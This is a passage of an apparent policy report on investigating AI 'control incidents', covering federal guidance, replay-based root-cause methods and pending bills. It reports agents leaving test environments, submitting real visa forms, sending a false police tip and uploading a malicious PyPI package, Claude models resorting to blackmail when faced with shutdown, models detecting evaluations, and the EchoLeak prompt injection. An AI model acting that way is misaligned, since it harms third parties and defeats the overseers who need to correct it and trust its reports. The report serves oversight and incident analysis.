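NIST's AI centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published their guidance in mid-October, about a week after the White House demand. It was much more detailed than the demand, but voluntary.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task or keep the agent under human oversight. An incident need not affect anyone outside the company or involve hacking, so an unauthorised payment or message could count. If an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions, however, the agencies treat its actions as instructed.

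A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. BRE's experience supports including near-misses, because fires that killed few or no people had shown the danger of combustible cladding long before Grenfell.

OpenAI's incident fits the definition because the model got past a security measure. Hoefer thought the visa applications looked much like a control incident. The police tip is less clear, since Anthropic had asked the model to invent tasks and had not forbidden it from using forms. The tip probably counts because the definition includes the word "implicit", and a rule against inventing evidence in a murder case hardly needs to be written down.

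In its press release, NSA (2026) described control incidents more narrowly than the guidance does, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company following that wording might not report an escape that did no damage outside its own network. Under the guidance, that escape would still be a control incident. The guidance is the better text to follow because a harmless escape can reveal the same weakness as a harmful one.

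The agencies divide the ten practices into five stages:

| Stage | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; prepare its staff and organisation to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; contain the activity and shut it down |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
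| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

Much of the advice on preparation applies directly to the year's incidents. Companies should give an agent access only to what its task requires and state the task's limits clearly. They should restrict the agent's network access, where possible to a list of approved destinations, and assume that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes. They should also run drills and work with independent outside auditors.

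Under the practice on evidence, as Hoefer summarised it, a company should keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and write a report. A company that does all this will have most of what a later investigator would need, including the records that no rule had required Microsoft to keep. The investigator may still need other methods to find the cause, since even a complete log may not show why a model chose one action over another.

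During recovery, companies should verify that their containment works before they let agents run again. OpenAI had done roughly this in September, when it kept its models paused until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

The last three practices say that companies should notify affected people and organisations, the government, and the public. The guidance provides channels for reporting incidents and near-misses to the three agencies. If enough companies use these channels, NIST could see which safeguards fail repeatedly, as a well-funded BRE might have done with fires.

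### What the practices leave out

The guidance's main omission is a government investigator. A company can follow all ten practices and still be the only organisation that examines the evidence. The government receives the company's notice but gains no right to read the logs, question the engineers or run the model again. The company can bring in outside auditors, but it chooses them.

The agencies have a reasonable defence, because only Congress can give them the power to compel evidence, and advice on emergencies has to address the people who can act within minutes. It would make little sense to wait for a federal team to reach the data centre before stopping an agent. But the need for speed explains why the company should respond first, not why nobody else should examine the cause afterwards.

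The guidance also has gaps in scope and severity scoring. Its practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to businesses that deploy such agents. The agencies ask each company to score the severity of its incidents but defer work on severity scores. Until there is a common scale, two companies could rate the same event differently, and their reports to NIST will be harder to compare.

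### Victims and lawsuits

Parnes (2026) argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies do ask companies to coordinate with affected parties and to set up a channel for outsiders to report problems.

But those measures help only if somebody realises that an AI agent was involved. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for ten weeks without knowing that a model had written it. A small firm that finds an intruder in its systems would also have difficulty telling that it was an AI agent, and it would have no investigator to call under any of the practices. The White House promised victims more when it told Anthropic to provide remediation, but it had no evident way to enforce this.

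Hoefer was more concerned about candour. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. A plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. Anthropic also filed for a stock market listing in October, so it may soon have public shareholders who could sue as well. Hoefer cited work by GovAI, an AI governance think tank, that recommends finding ways to encourage early and candid reports. Legal protection like that for NIST's building reports is one way to do so.

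The risk of lawsuits did not stop Anthropic or OpenAI from publishing in 2026. It may have affected what they wrote, but outsiders cannot tell, because Anthropic gave other reasons for withholding detail. The incentive problem begins before a company writes its report, when it decides whether to search for incidents. Anthropic learned of the police tip by searching its own logs, and was criticised for taking two months to find it. A company that never searched would have had nothing to disclose, and the Philadelphia police might never have known.

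## How investigators could establish the cause of an AI failure

When a company searches its logs and finds an incident, somebody still has to work out why the agent acted as it did. Turri (2026) described this as one of the difficulties in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a talk at NIST's May workshop. People can observe what an AI system did, but it is hard to infer the cause from that. Unlike someone investigating a building collapse, an AI investigator can run the same system again, hundreds of times if necessary, and change one condition to see whether the failure goes away.

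### The evidence and how long it lasts

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools, such as a browser or a bank account. Some of the logs come from the scaffolding, which is the ordinary software that assembles a model's instructions, passes its commands to tools and filters the results.

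| Evidence | Who usually holds it | How soon it may disappear | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the developer and user, and everything else the model read | The developer, or the business running the agent | Immediately, or after weeks or years, depending on the contract | What the task was, and whether a web page or email redirected the agent |
| The model's written reasoning, answers and actions | The developer or the business | The same | What the agent did, in what order, and the reasons it gave |
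| Scaffolding logs | Whoever built the agent | No common period | Whether a filter or other safeguard failed |
| Exact model version and settings | The developer | When the developer updates or retires the model | Whether a replay uses the same system |
| Training records and change logs | The developer | No common period | Which changes could have made the behaviour more likely |
| Tool versions, permissions and error messages | The business, the user or the tool's supplier | At the next update | What the agent was able to do, and whether a tool failed |
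| The website or account before and after | The outside service, sometimes the user | Within minutes on a live site | What the agent found and what it changed |

The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices.

Logs can disappear quickly. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers have nothing stored. Anthropic found the false police tip in its own test logs after 72 days. If a customer's agent had sent the tip under the 30-day default, Anthropic would have deleted the log six weeks earlier.

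Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for agents that handle money or use people's accounts, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. These logs also contain people's private messages, so keeping everything puts privacy at risk. As a compromise, the researchers suggest including redacted logs in the incident report and giving the full ones to investigators who ask. After a severe incident, the developer could also let investigators work with the model on its premises or through a special connection, with help from its technical staff.

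*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) would add the company's internal records, such as those showing who approved a change and which safeguards were supposed to be in place. Investigators need these records because a log may show that an agent had internet access but not why anyone thought that was safe.

### Three groups of causes

In aviation, investigators trace a crash from the pilot's error to the airline's supervision and working practices. Ezell and colleagues take a similar approach to AI agents, dividing the causes of failure into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, the feedback it received, its standing instructions and its scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to the case, such as a vague request, a website that fails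 to load or a page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry that action out.

In the visa case, the broken practice form was a contextual factor and submitting the real form was a bad decision. If training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any means, that would be a system factor, and all three could be present at once.

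Cognitive errors come closest to the harm, but investigators should also look for what caused them. "The agent misunderstood its task" describes a failure more than it explains it, because something in the training or the situation produced the misunderstanding. Ezell and colleagues also point out that "cognitive error" refers to visible behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

EchoLeak, a security flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little outsiders can conclude without the logs. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for its user's wishes, or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Clearer labelling of untrusted text might prevent the first failure, but it would do little to prevent the second.

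### A fault tree for an agent that leaves its task

Engineers often organise possible causes in a fault tree. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) describes the method as top-down and deductive. The analyst starts with the failure, asks what could have directly produced it, and then asks the same question about each answer. Some branches need all of their causes to be present, while others need only one. A small tree for an agent that submits a real form might look like this:

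- The agent submits a real form outside its task. This requires **all** of the following:
  - The agent turns away from the practice site, for which **any one** of these is enough:
    - the practice form does not load;
    - the instructions do not say which sites are allowed;
    - hidden text on a page sends it elsewhere.
  - The agent goes ahead instead of stopping to report a problem, for which **any one** of these is enough:
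    - its training rewarded finishing tasks by any route;
    - it takes the real site for a practice copy.
  - Nothing stops the submission, which requires **both** of these:
    - the network allows access to the real site;
    - no monitor blocks the submission in time.

Investigators can use the tree to compare remedies. Repairing the practice form would remove only one of the reasons the agent might turn away from it, while cutting off access to the real site would block every path to the submission.

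According to Sidhu and colleagues, Simon Mylius showed in 2024 that language models can draft such trees by suggesting causes from incident reports. This quickly produces a list of possible causes, but investigators still need to test them, especially if the company that wrote the report left something out.

Engineers can use a fault tree to calculate the risk of a combined failure by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, as long as the parts fail independently. But an AI agent that is blocked from one route can take another, so closing one branch of the tree can make another more likely. For AI incidents, a fault tree is therefore more useful as a checklist than for calculating risk.

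### From the logs to rival explanations

An investigation would start by preserving evidence. The company would suspend automatic deletion and save the exact model, its settings and its scaffolding. The organisation the agent affected would save its own records. Investigators should also copy any outside website at once, because its owner may change it the same day.

They would then combine the agent's steps, the network records and the affected organisation's records into one timeline. The timeline should begin well before the harm. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a traditional program typically produces an error where it fails, but an agent can fail silently, and the effects of a bad decision may not show until many steps later.

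In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that in 72 per cent of failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88 per cent of those cases, no agent acted on it. The timeline should therefore show when the first warning appeared, as well as when the agent did harm.

A timeline shows only what came before the failure. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", warns that a harmful action alone does not prove that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes. It notes that researchers who have looked into alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. That is a good reason for caution, but not for assuming that the next case will be benign too.

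Investigators should write down the rival explanations before testing any of them, along with the result that would count against each. For the agent in the fault tree, the list might begin like this:

| Possible explanation | What to change in a replay | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The broken form led the agent to look elsewhere | Repair the practice form | The agent still leaves its task as often |
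| The instructions left real sites open | Add a sentence forbidding real sites | The same |
| Hidden text redirected the agent | Remove the text | The same |
| The agent took the real site for a copy | State plainly that the site is real | The same |
| A stage of training encouraged the behaviour | Use a copy of the model saved before that stage | The earlier copy leaves its task just as often |

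### Running the agent again

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a replay method that holds the earlier steps fixed and changes only what the model sees at the decision in question. Repeating the whole task from the beginning would be simpler, but the agent might then take a different path for reasons unrelated to the suspected cause.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that claims about why an agent failed should generally rest on a test of this kind. In many studies, a person or an AI model instead reads the finished transcript and names the cause. But even a careful reader can't tell a cause from something that merely happened in the same run.

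A replay also needs a control. Suppose an investigator replaces one of the agent's decisions, and the agent then completes its task in three of five replays. That is much weaker evidence that the decision caused the failure if the agent also succeeds in two of five replays when she changes nothing.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) subtracts this baseline. Canale and Soulis gave 13 AI models the records of 62 failed runs by smaller agents in a simulated retailer's back office. Each model had to pick one step and suggest a better action, which Canale and Soulis tested by replay. The best model's suggestions raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the baseline, but there were five failures that no model could repair. AI models could therefore help investigators find promising explanations, which somebody would still have to test.

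Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a correction that works may not identify the original cause. For example, sprinklers would probably have controlled the Station nightclub fire, but fireworks started it.

### An example with 200 replays

In this example, whose figures are invented, an agent has submitted a form on a real website during a test, much as Anthropic's model did with the visa applications. Investigators restore the agent to the moment before it opens the practice form. They let it continue 200 times with that form working and 200 times with it broken, keeping everything else the same.

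| Invented figures | Replays | Times the agent leaves its task | Observed rate | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice form works | 200 | 0 | 0% | At most about 1.5% |
| Practice form is broken | 200 | 14 | 7% | About 4% to 11% |

The ranges allow for luck. Zero departures in 200 replays does not mean that the agent never leaves its task when the form works. If the true rate were 1.5 per cent, about one set of 200 replays in 20 would still contain no departures. (A quick way to get this limit is to divide three by the number of replays.)

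If the broken form made no difference, the chance of all 14 departures falling in the group with the broken form would be about one in 20,000. This is strong evidence that the broken form triggers the behaviour, and the company can expect far fewer departures if it keeps the form working.

But the agent stayed within its task in the other 186 replays with the broken form. The broken form gave it an occasion to leave the task and does not explain why it sometimes did. Investigators also cannot learn anything about training from these replays, because they all used the same trained model. The agent could have left its task in 14 of 200 replays because its training rewarded finishing by any means, or because its training never included a broken form.

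The investigators could repeat the test with a copy of the model saved before a particular stage of training. They could also tell the agent to stop if the form fails. If the departures then ended, the company would have a fix but still wouldn't know why the agent needed the instruction.

An investigator who runs too few replays might wrongly dismiss a real cause. If the true rate of departures with the broken form is 7 per cent, five replays would show none about 70 per cent of the time.

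In one of the Anthropic break-ins, a single run was misleading. An unreleased research model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real, which looked reassuring. But when Anthropic replayed the incident from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most replays.

### Whether the replay matches the original

A replay can differ from the original run without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state five times and had a fixed program, not an AI model, continue the run. The five replays always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 of them when the failure rate was 20 per cent.

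The saved states had left out one detail, the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position made every copy match the original. Investigators should therefore compare their replays with the original run, since replays that agree with each other may all be wrong in the same way.

How well a replay matches also depends on what investigators compare. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-ran the recorded commands from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Under the declared settings, they reproduced 42 runs on every check, including all the text on the screen. When they also reset the random numbers before each step, they reproduced 68. Most of the difference came from small variations in the text. When they compared only the final databases and test results, they reproduced 66 runs without the reset and 70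 with it.

Those variations might still matter if a model were reading the text, because it could react to them. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce a run exactly if the model is available only through a company's servers. A test like the one with 200 replays does not need an exact match, because it compares how often a behaviour occurs. However, the restored conditions must still produce the behaviour at the same rate as the original ones.

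Outside services are harder to restore than random numbers. A visa website, for example, may have changed since the incident, and investigators can't test it by submitting hundreds of false applications. They would have to build a copy, which might lack a detail that contributed to the failure. In Anthropic's longer replays of its break-ins, another Claude model simulated the responses of the outside systems, and Anthropic acknowledged that the simulated responses could not perfectly reproduce the real ones.

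A model may also detect that it is dealing with a copy. METR (2026) uses the term "evaluation awareness" for when an AI system detects that it is being evaluated. When Anthropic rebuilt one of the break-ins as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about inferring how they would behave on the real internet. Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for incidents that began as tests, since the original conditions were artificial too.

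### What the model wrote about its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. An investigator would naturally look there for an explanation, but relying on that reasoning misled Anthropic in July. The company described the first three break-ins as closer to operational failures because Claude had repeatedly written that the real internet was a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs.

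In the worst of the break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

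Anthropic then replayed the moment just before the model committed to the upload, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent. But the model still acted outside its test environment about 45 per cent of the time, roughly the same rate as before. If its stated belief had been driving the action, that rate should have changed too.

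A plain statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of the replays that included this statement, the model looked for a simulated way to upload it.

In another experiment, a reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. This suggests that the model tended to continue with whatever it was already doing. An investigator would probably miss this explanation by reading the model's reasons.

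Investigators can use interpretability tools to check a model's statements against the numbers it computes internally. Anthropic used one tool that turns those numbers into a written description and another that measures how strongly they match particular words. The descriptions can be wrong, and single words are hard to interpret, so Anthropic gave significant weight only to ideas that both tools detected. The results "weakly" suggested that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Such evidence could help an investigator decide where to look next, but it is too weak to establish a cause.

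Anthropic still places the most trust in a model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience with them. For this incident, Anthropic's own results are a good reason to trust the replays more, because the replays helped correct an explanation based on the model's written reasoning.

### Looking for a cause in the training

Training is the hardest part to investigate. Anthropic examined its production models and training data back to the Claude 4 series to look for the source of the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident. It found examples of such reasoning during training, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly encouraging it. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, but it found that adding more training on good conduct reduced the problem.

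Developers have also had to revise their explanations. In one set of tests, Claude models often resorted to blackmail when faced with being shut down. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic first suspected the later stages of training. It now believes that the behaviour came from the earlier stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and that later training failed to suppress it. An investigator would look at different records depending on which explanation they were testing.

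Sometimes no single change may be at fault. Ezell and colleagues recount how an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, might have caused the problem in combination. To test that, investigators would have to retrain the model with different combinations of changes, which could be very expensive.

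METR wants independent investigators to ask whether misbehaviour came from specific training runs, and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with the cause. The Decoder reported that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's break-ins gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. NIST's building investigations take much longer, but its teams also have to search through physical debris.

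### Stating confidence, and the comparison with buildings

A good report would give a separate level of confidence for each part of the explanation. In the invented example, investigators could be highly confident that the broken form triggered the behaviour, but would have to report that they did not know what training contributed. Otherwise the company might repair the form and consider the matter closed.

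Investigators should also explain how they counted departures. Anthropic mostly used AI models to classify the results of its replays, and it trusted comparisons between conditions more than any single rate. This is sensible, because a classifier that misses some departures will probably miss them in both groups. With only 400 replays, investigators could read all 14 departures and a sample of the rest themselves.

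NIST's building investigators face some of the same limits. In the World Trade Center investigation, they too worked with missing evidence and uncertain model inputs. They also face random variation, since two fires in identical rooms will not burn in exactly the same way. An AI investigator who can run 200 replays can measure such variation much better than NIST could with its two nightclub test burns.

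In other respects, the building investigator has an easier job. An AI system may behave differently when it is being tested and may give a misleading explanation of why it failed, problems that don't arise with steel. Engineers also have a well-tested theory of how heat weakens steel, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a training run leads to a particular action.

The loss of a retired model is avoidable. Unlike the World Trade Center, a model can be copied exactly, and a company can store the copy and its settings for very little compared with the cost of training. If investigators find that the model is gone, it will be because somebody deleted it and no rule required the company to keep a copy.

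## Ways to give NIST an AI investigation team

CAISI seems the natural place for an AI investigation team. Its staff already test advanced models, and other parts of NIST have investigated building failures for more than twenty years. But the centre is small, has no permanent director and is becoming less independent of the White House. Most of the bills that would strengthen it deal with testing or reporting, not investigation.

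### The AI centre in late 2026

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total closer to $15 million, because the centre is also spending a $10 million federal loan over two years. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. An AI inquiry on the scale of the Surfside investigation would cost more than half of the centre's regular appropriation.

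Transformer reported that people in Washington widely regard the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in the government. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions. But the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for several of their 2026 models list multiple weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre.

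In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing the centre's voluntary testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no reason. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. By August members of Congress were asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

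The White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, in April, four days after he started. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

In October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who asked not to be named, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White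 House office.

Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That argument is reasonable for a body that advises on policy, since the centre's tests seem to have had little influence when the administration restricted exports of two Anthropic models. But it is much weaker for a body that investigates, because an AI failure may involve a company the White House favours, a company it is fighting, or a federal agency's own AI agent.

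### What the proposals would allow

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes closer than any other bill to giving the Commerce Department an investigator's powers. Under H.R. 9477, from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, the Secretary of Commerce would decide which models are risky enough to cover. Their developers would have seven days to report certain events, such as a model trying to evade human oversight or gain unauthorised access to a system. They would also have to report near-misses in which only luck had prevented a serious risk. The Secretary could subpoena records and witnesses, conduct investigations and impose penalties of up to $2 million per day of violation.

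However, the Secretary could use these powers only to enforce the duty to report. A report must include what the developer knows about the cause, so officials could demand records to check whether the developer had left something out. But if the developer did not know why its agent acted as it did, it would have complied with the law, and the Secretary could not use the subpoena to find out. The bill also does not mention NIST, so the Secretary could give the work to another part of the department.

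Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a much broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would authorise $100 million a year for three years for the centre. Developers would have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", such as losing control of a model. The centre would also license private auditors to check the developers. Transformer reported that the draft had almost no chance of passing in this Congress because it would override state AI laws, and that its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

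One of those parts is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, which shortens the deadline for reports to 72 hours. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, not NIST, would receive them. The Under Secretary would have to review each developer's report, but the provisions on incidents do not empower the Under Secretary to examine the system that failed. Licensed auditors would have much better access, including to unredacted records, staff and systems. But each of the largest developers would choose its own auditor, who would assess how the company manages catastrophic risks in general.

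The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has advanced further than H.R. 9477 but would grant less power. It would establish the centre in law, inside NIST, with $20 million a year. The Director could evaluate any relevant AI system, and could therefore examine one that had failed if the company agreed. But the bill explicitly gives the Director no regulatory or enforcement authority. Obernolte, its sponsor, called the funding "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, according to Roll Call. Transformer reported that a House rule limited the bill to $20 million.

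Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed giving NIST a duty much like an investigator's. Under his *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), NIST would run a public database of AI incidents. For each incident it reviewed, its Director would have to identify causal factors in the system, its deployment and the way people operated it. But companies and researchers would submit information voluntarily and NIST could not demand more, so the Director would have to explain failures from whatever they chose to send. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a House bill that would create a similar voluntary database of AI flaws, without the duty to identify causes.

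Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published an AI safety framework without bill text on 7 October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that NIST would set safety standards for advanced models, the government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and developers would have to report safety incidents. A committee aide said the penalties were undecided and could be civil or criminal.

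The researcher Alejandro Ortega went further in 2025, proposing that developers notify a government agency of incidents and that the agency analyze their root causes. The agency would then help to change the developer's safety and security procedures. This would link findings to changes more directly than NIST's building investigations do. But an agency that had approved a company's procedures would have to judge its own work if those procedures later failed.

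| Proposal | Who could investigate the cause | Power to compel evidence | What the public would see | Penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Nobody; Commerce could investigate failures to report | Subpoenas, but only to enforce reporting | Nothing; the law exempts reports from disclosure | Up to $2 million a day | Introduced 25 June 2026; in committee |
| Great American AI Act | Nobody; the centre would review reports | None in the incident provisions | Company information only with the company's consent | Up to $1 million a day | Discussion draft |
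| FRONTIER Act | Nobody; an Under Secretary would review reports | None in the incident provisions; auditors have access | Anonymised totals in a yearly report to Congress | Up to $1 million a day | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The centre, if the company agreed | None | Evaluations, if the Director chose; company information only with consent | None | Passed committee 25 June 2026 |
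| Secure AI Development Act | NIST, from voluntary reports | None in the incident provisions | Anonymised database | None for incidents | Proposed July 2026 |
| Cantwell framework | Not specified | Not specified | Risks and safeguards that developers disclose | Undecided | Principles only |
| Ortega's scheme | A government agency | Would need a new law | Not specified here | Would need a new law | Research proposal |

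H.R. 9477, H.R. 9333 and the incident provisions of the two broader Obernolte bills would therefore only provide for collecting reports. The review-board bill of November and Senator Markey's bill would create bodies to investigate incidents, but outside NIST.

None of these bills was close to becoming law that autumn. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists H.R. 9477 as referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, though two Democrats joined it as cosponsors in August (PolicyRisk, *AI Incident Reporting Act*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this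 Summer*, 2026).

### Starting an investigation and keeping the evidence

Congress could let a team investigate only when an AI system has done great harm. The FRONTIER Act and the Great American draft both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. If a team needed actual harm on that scale, it would have few cases, and companies would know when to expect an investigation. But the team could not have investigated the visa applications, the false police tip or OpenAI's training run.

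The alternative is to count potential harm, as the 2002 Act does for buildings. A team could then learn from a harmless escape before a similar one did damage. But almost any incident in which an agent gets past a safeguard could qualify, which would give the Director a lot of discretion and companies a reason to lobby. NIST could limit both by publishing a scoring system like the one it uses for disasters. The score might reflect how much harm was possible, how many other companies run similar systems and whether the cause is already known. Most cases would get a review lasting a few days, and a few would get a full team.

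Congress could also let the team order a company to preserve its records once an incident comes to light. Such an order would cost little and affect only the company involved, but it comes too late if records are deleted during the months an incident goes unnoticed. A standing rule requiring companies to keep certain records at all times would protect the evidence better, but it would reduce users' privacy.

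A standing rule could cover model versions, settings and the logs of the riskiest agents, while an order could cover everything else. The FRONTIER Act, if passed, would make long retention periods familiar to large developers, because they would have to keep each compliance audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years.

### Access to the company and the model

The centre could get some access without a new law by adding an incident clause to its testing agreements. A company would promise to preserve its logs, make its engineers available and let NIST staff replay the failure. METR's agreement with Anthropic shows that a company will accept an outside investigation on such terms. Both sides could settle the details before an accident, so that NIST could start work the day it happened.

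But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a company can refuse to renew it after an embarrassing finding. A subpoena can compel anyone, including a small business that deployed somebody else's agent, though enforcing one may take months in court. NIST's rules for building investigations allow both requests and subpoenas, and an AI team would need both too, because companies with more to hide are less likely to sign a contract.

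The hardest evidence to share is the model itself. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. If the government held its own copy, investigators could replay an incident without relying on the company whose conduct was in question. Warner's bill would move toward this by giving the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. But that would not cover a model that failed during training, as OpenAI's did. A government copy would also be another target for thieves, and NIST would need expensive computers to run it.

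Investigators could instead work on the developer's premises, which is cheaper and keeps the weights where they are. The FRONTIER Act would let large developers require this of their compliance auditors and forbid them to copy or remove material. However, the company could provide a slightly different model, by mistake or on purpose. A cryptographic hash would guard against this. It is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. If the company recorded the hash of every model it ran, NIST could confirm that it was replaying the right one. Working on the premises with this check would probably be enough for most incidents.

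### Lawsuits, prosecutors and intelligence agencies

The 2002 Act keeps a team's report out of suits for damages but leaves the underlying evidence available. Moran's bill would go further by barring anyone from using a company's incident report, or material created solely to prepare it, in a civil or criminal case against that company. It would also bar federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the company, except to enforce the reporting rules or deal with a risk to public safety or national security.

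Broad protection should make companies more candid. The argument against it is that victims of AI failures depend on companies' records even more than victims of a building collapse do, because these failures leave no rubble for the victims' own experts to examine.

Moran's bill partly addresses this concern. The original logs exist for other reasons, so a victim's lawyer could still demand them in court. The lawyer might not be able to demand replays that a company ran only for its report, though these could be the best evidence of the cause. A fair rule would protect interviews and the team's report, but let victims obtain the original logs and have their own experts repeat the replays.

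Deciding which investigators go first should be easier with AI than with buildings. At Surfside, NIST and the litigants argued over slabs that only one of them could cut. With AI, the FBI, a court and a NIST team can each have an identical copy of the logs, and one team's replay does not interfere with the next team's. There is still a case for letting prosecutors interview witnesses first, because an engineer who has already given NIST an account may be harder to question for a trial. But other companies may be running the same kind of agent and need to know what went wrong before a trial could establish it, which is a reason to let NIST go first.

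The White House has not said how it would settle such conflicts. Its October statement, which Curi and colleagues published, told companies to "fully cooperate with federal and state law enforcement authorities" but did not mention a technical investigation. Congress could copy the rule in the 2002 Act, under which a team loses its priority only if the Attorney General finds signs of a crime. It could also require the team to keep working from copies after losing priority.

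Intelligence agencies pose a different problem, because the most important part of the explanation for an incident could become classified. If an agent escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, the government might keep the flaw secret for its own use. It has a process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, and Warner's bill would have agencies review whether that process can handle flaws in AI systems. There are good reasons to keep a dangerous flaw secret until companies have repaired it, but a fixed deadline for reconsidering the decision would prevent the secrecy from becoming permanent.

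### Staff and publication

Permanent investigators could begin at once and would remember earlier cases. They would also be free to follow up on recommendations, as NIST's engineers did after Joplin. But they would be expensive, especially in years with few serious incidents, and AI companies can pay far more than the government. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the Commerce Secretary pay scientists and engineers up to the Vice President's salary, but for no more than 15 appointments.

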